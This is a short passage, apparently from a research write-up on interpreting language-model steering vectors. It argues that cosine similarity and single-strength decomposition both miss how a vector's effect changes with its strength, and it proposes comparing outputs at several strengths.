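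The method would also miss that Hewitt's vector makes the model do a different task at each of four strengths. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a given text gets the same score at all four. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead interprets vectors by their effects. It splits a vector into parts, steers the model with each part, and has a language model describe how the answers differ from unsteered ones. But it interprets each part at a single intermediate strength, which would reveal at most one of Hewitt's four tasks. Repeating the comparison at several strengths would show whether increasing the strength produces more of the same behaviour or a different one.
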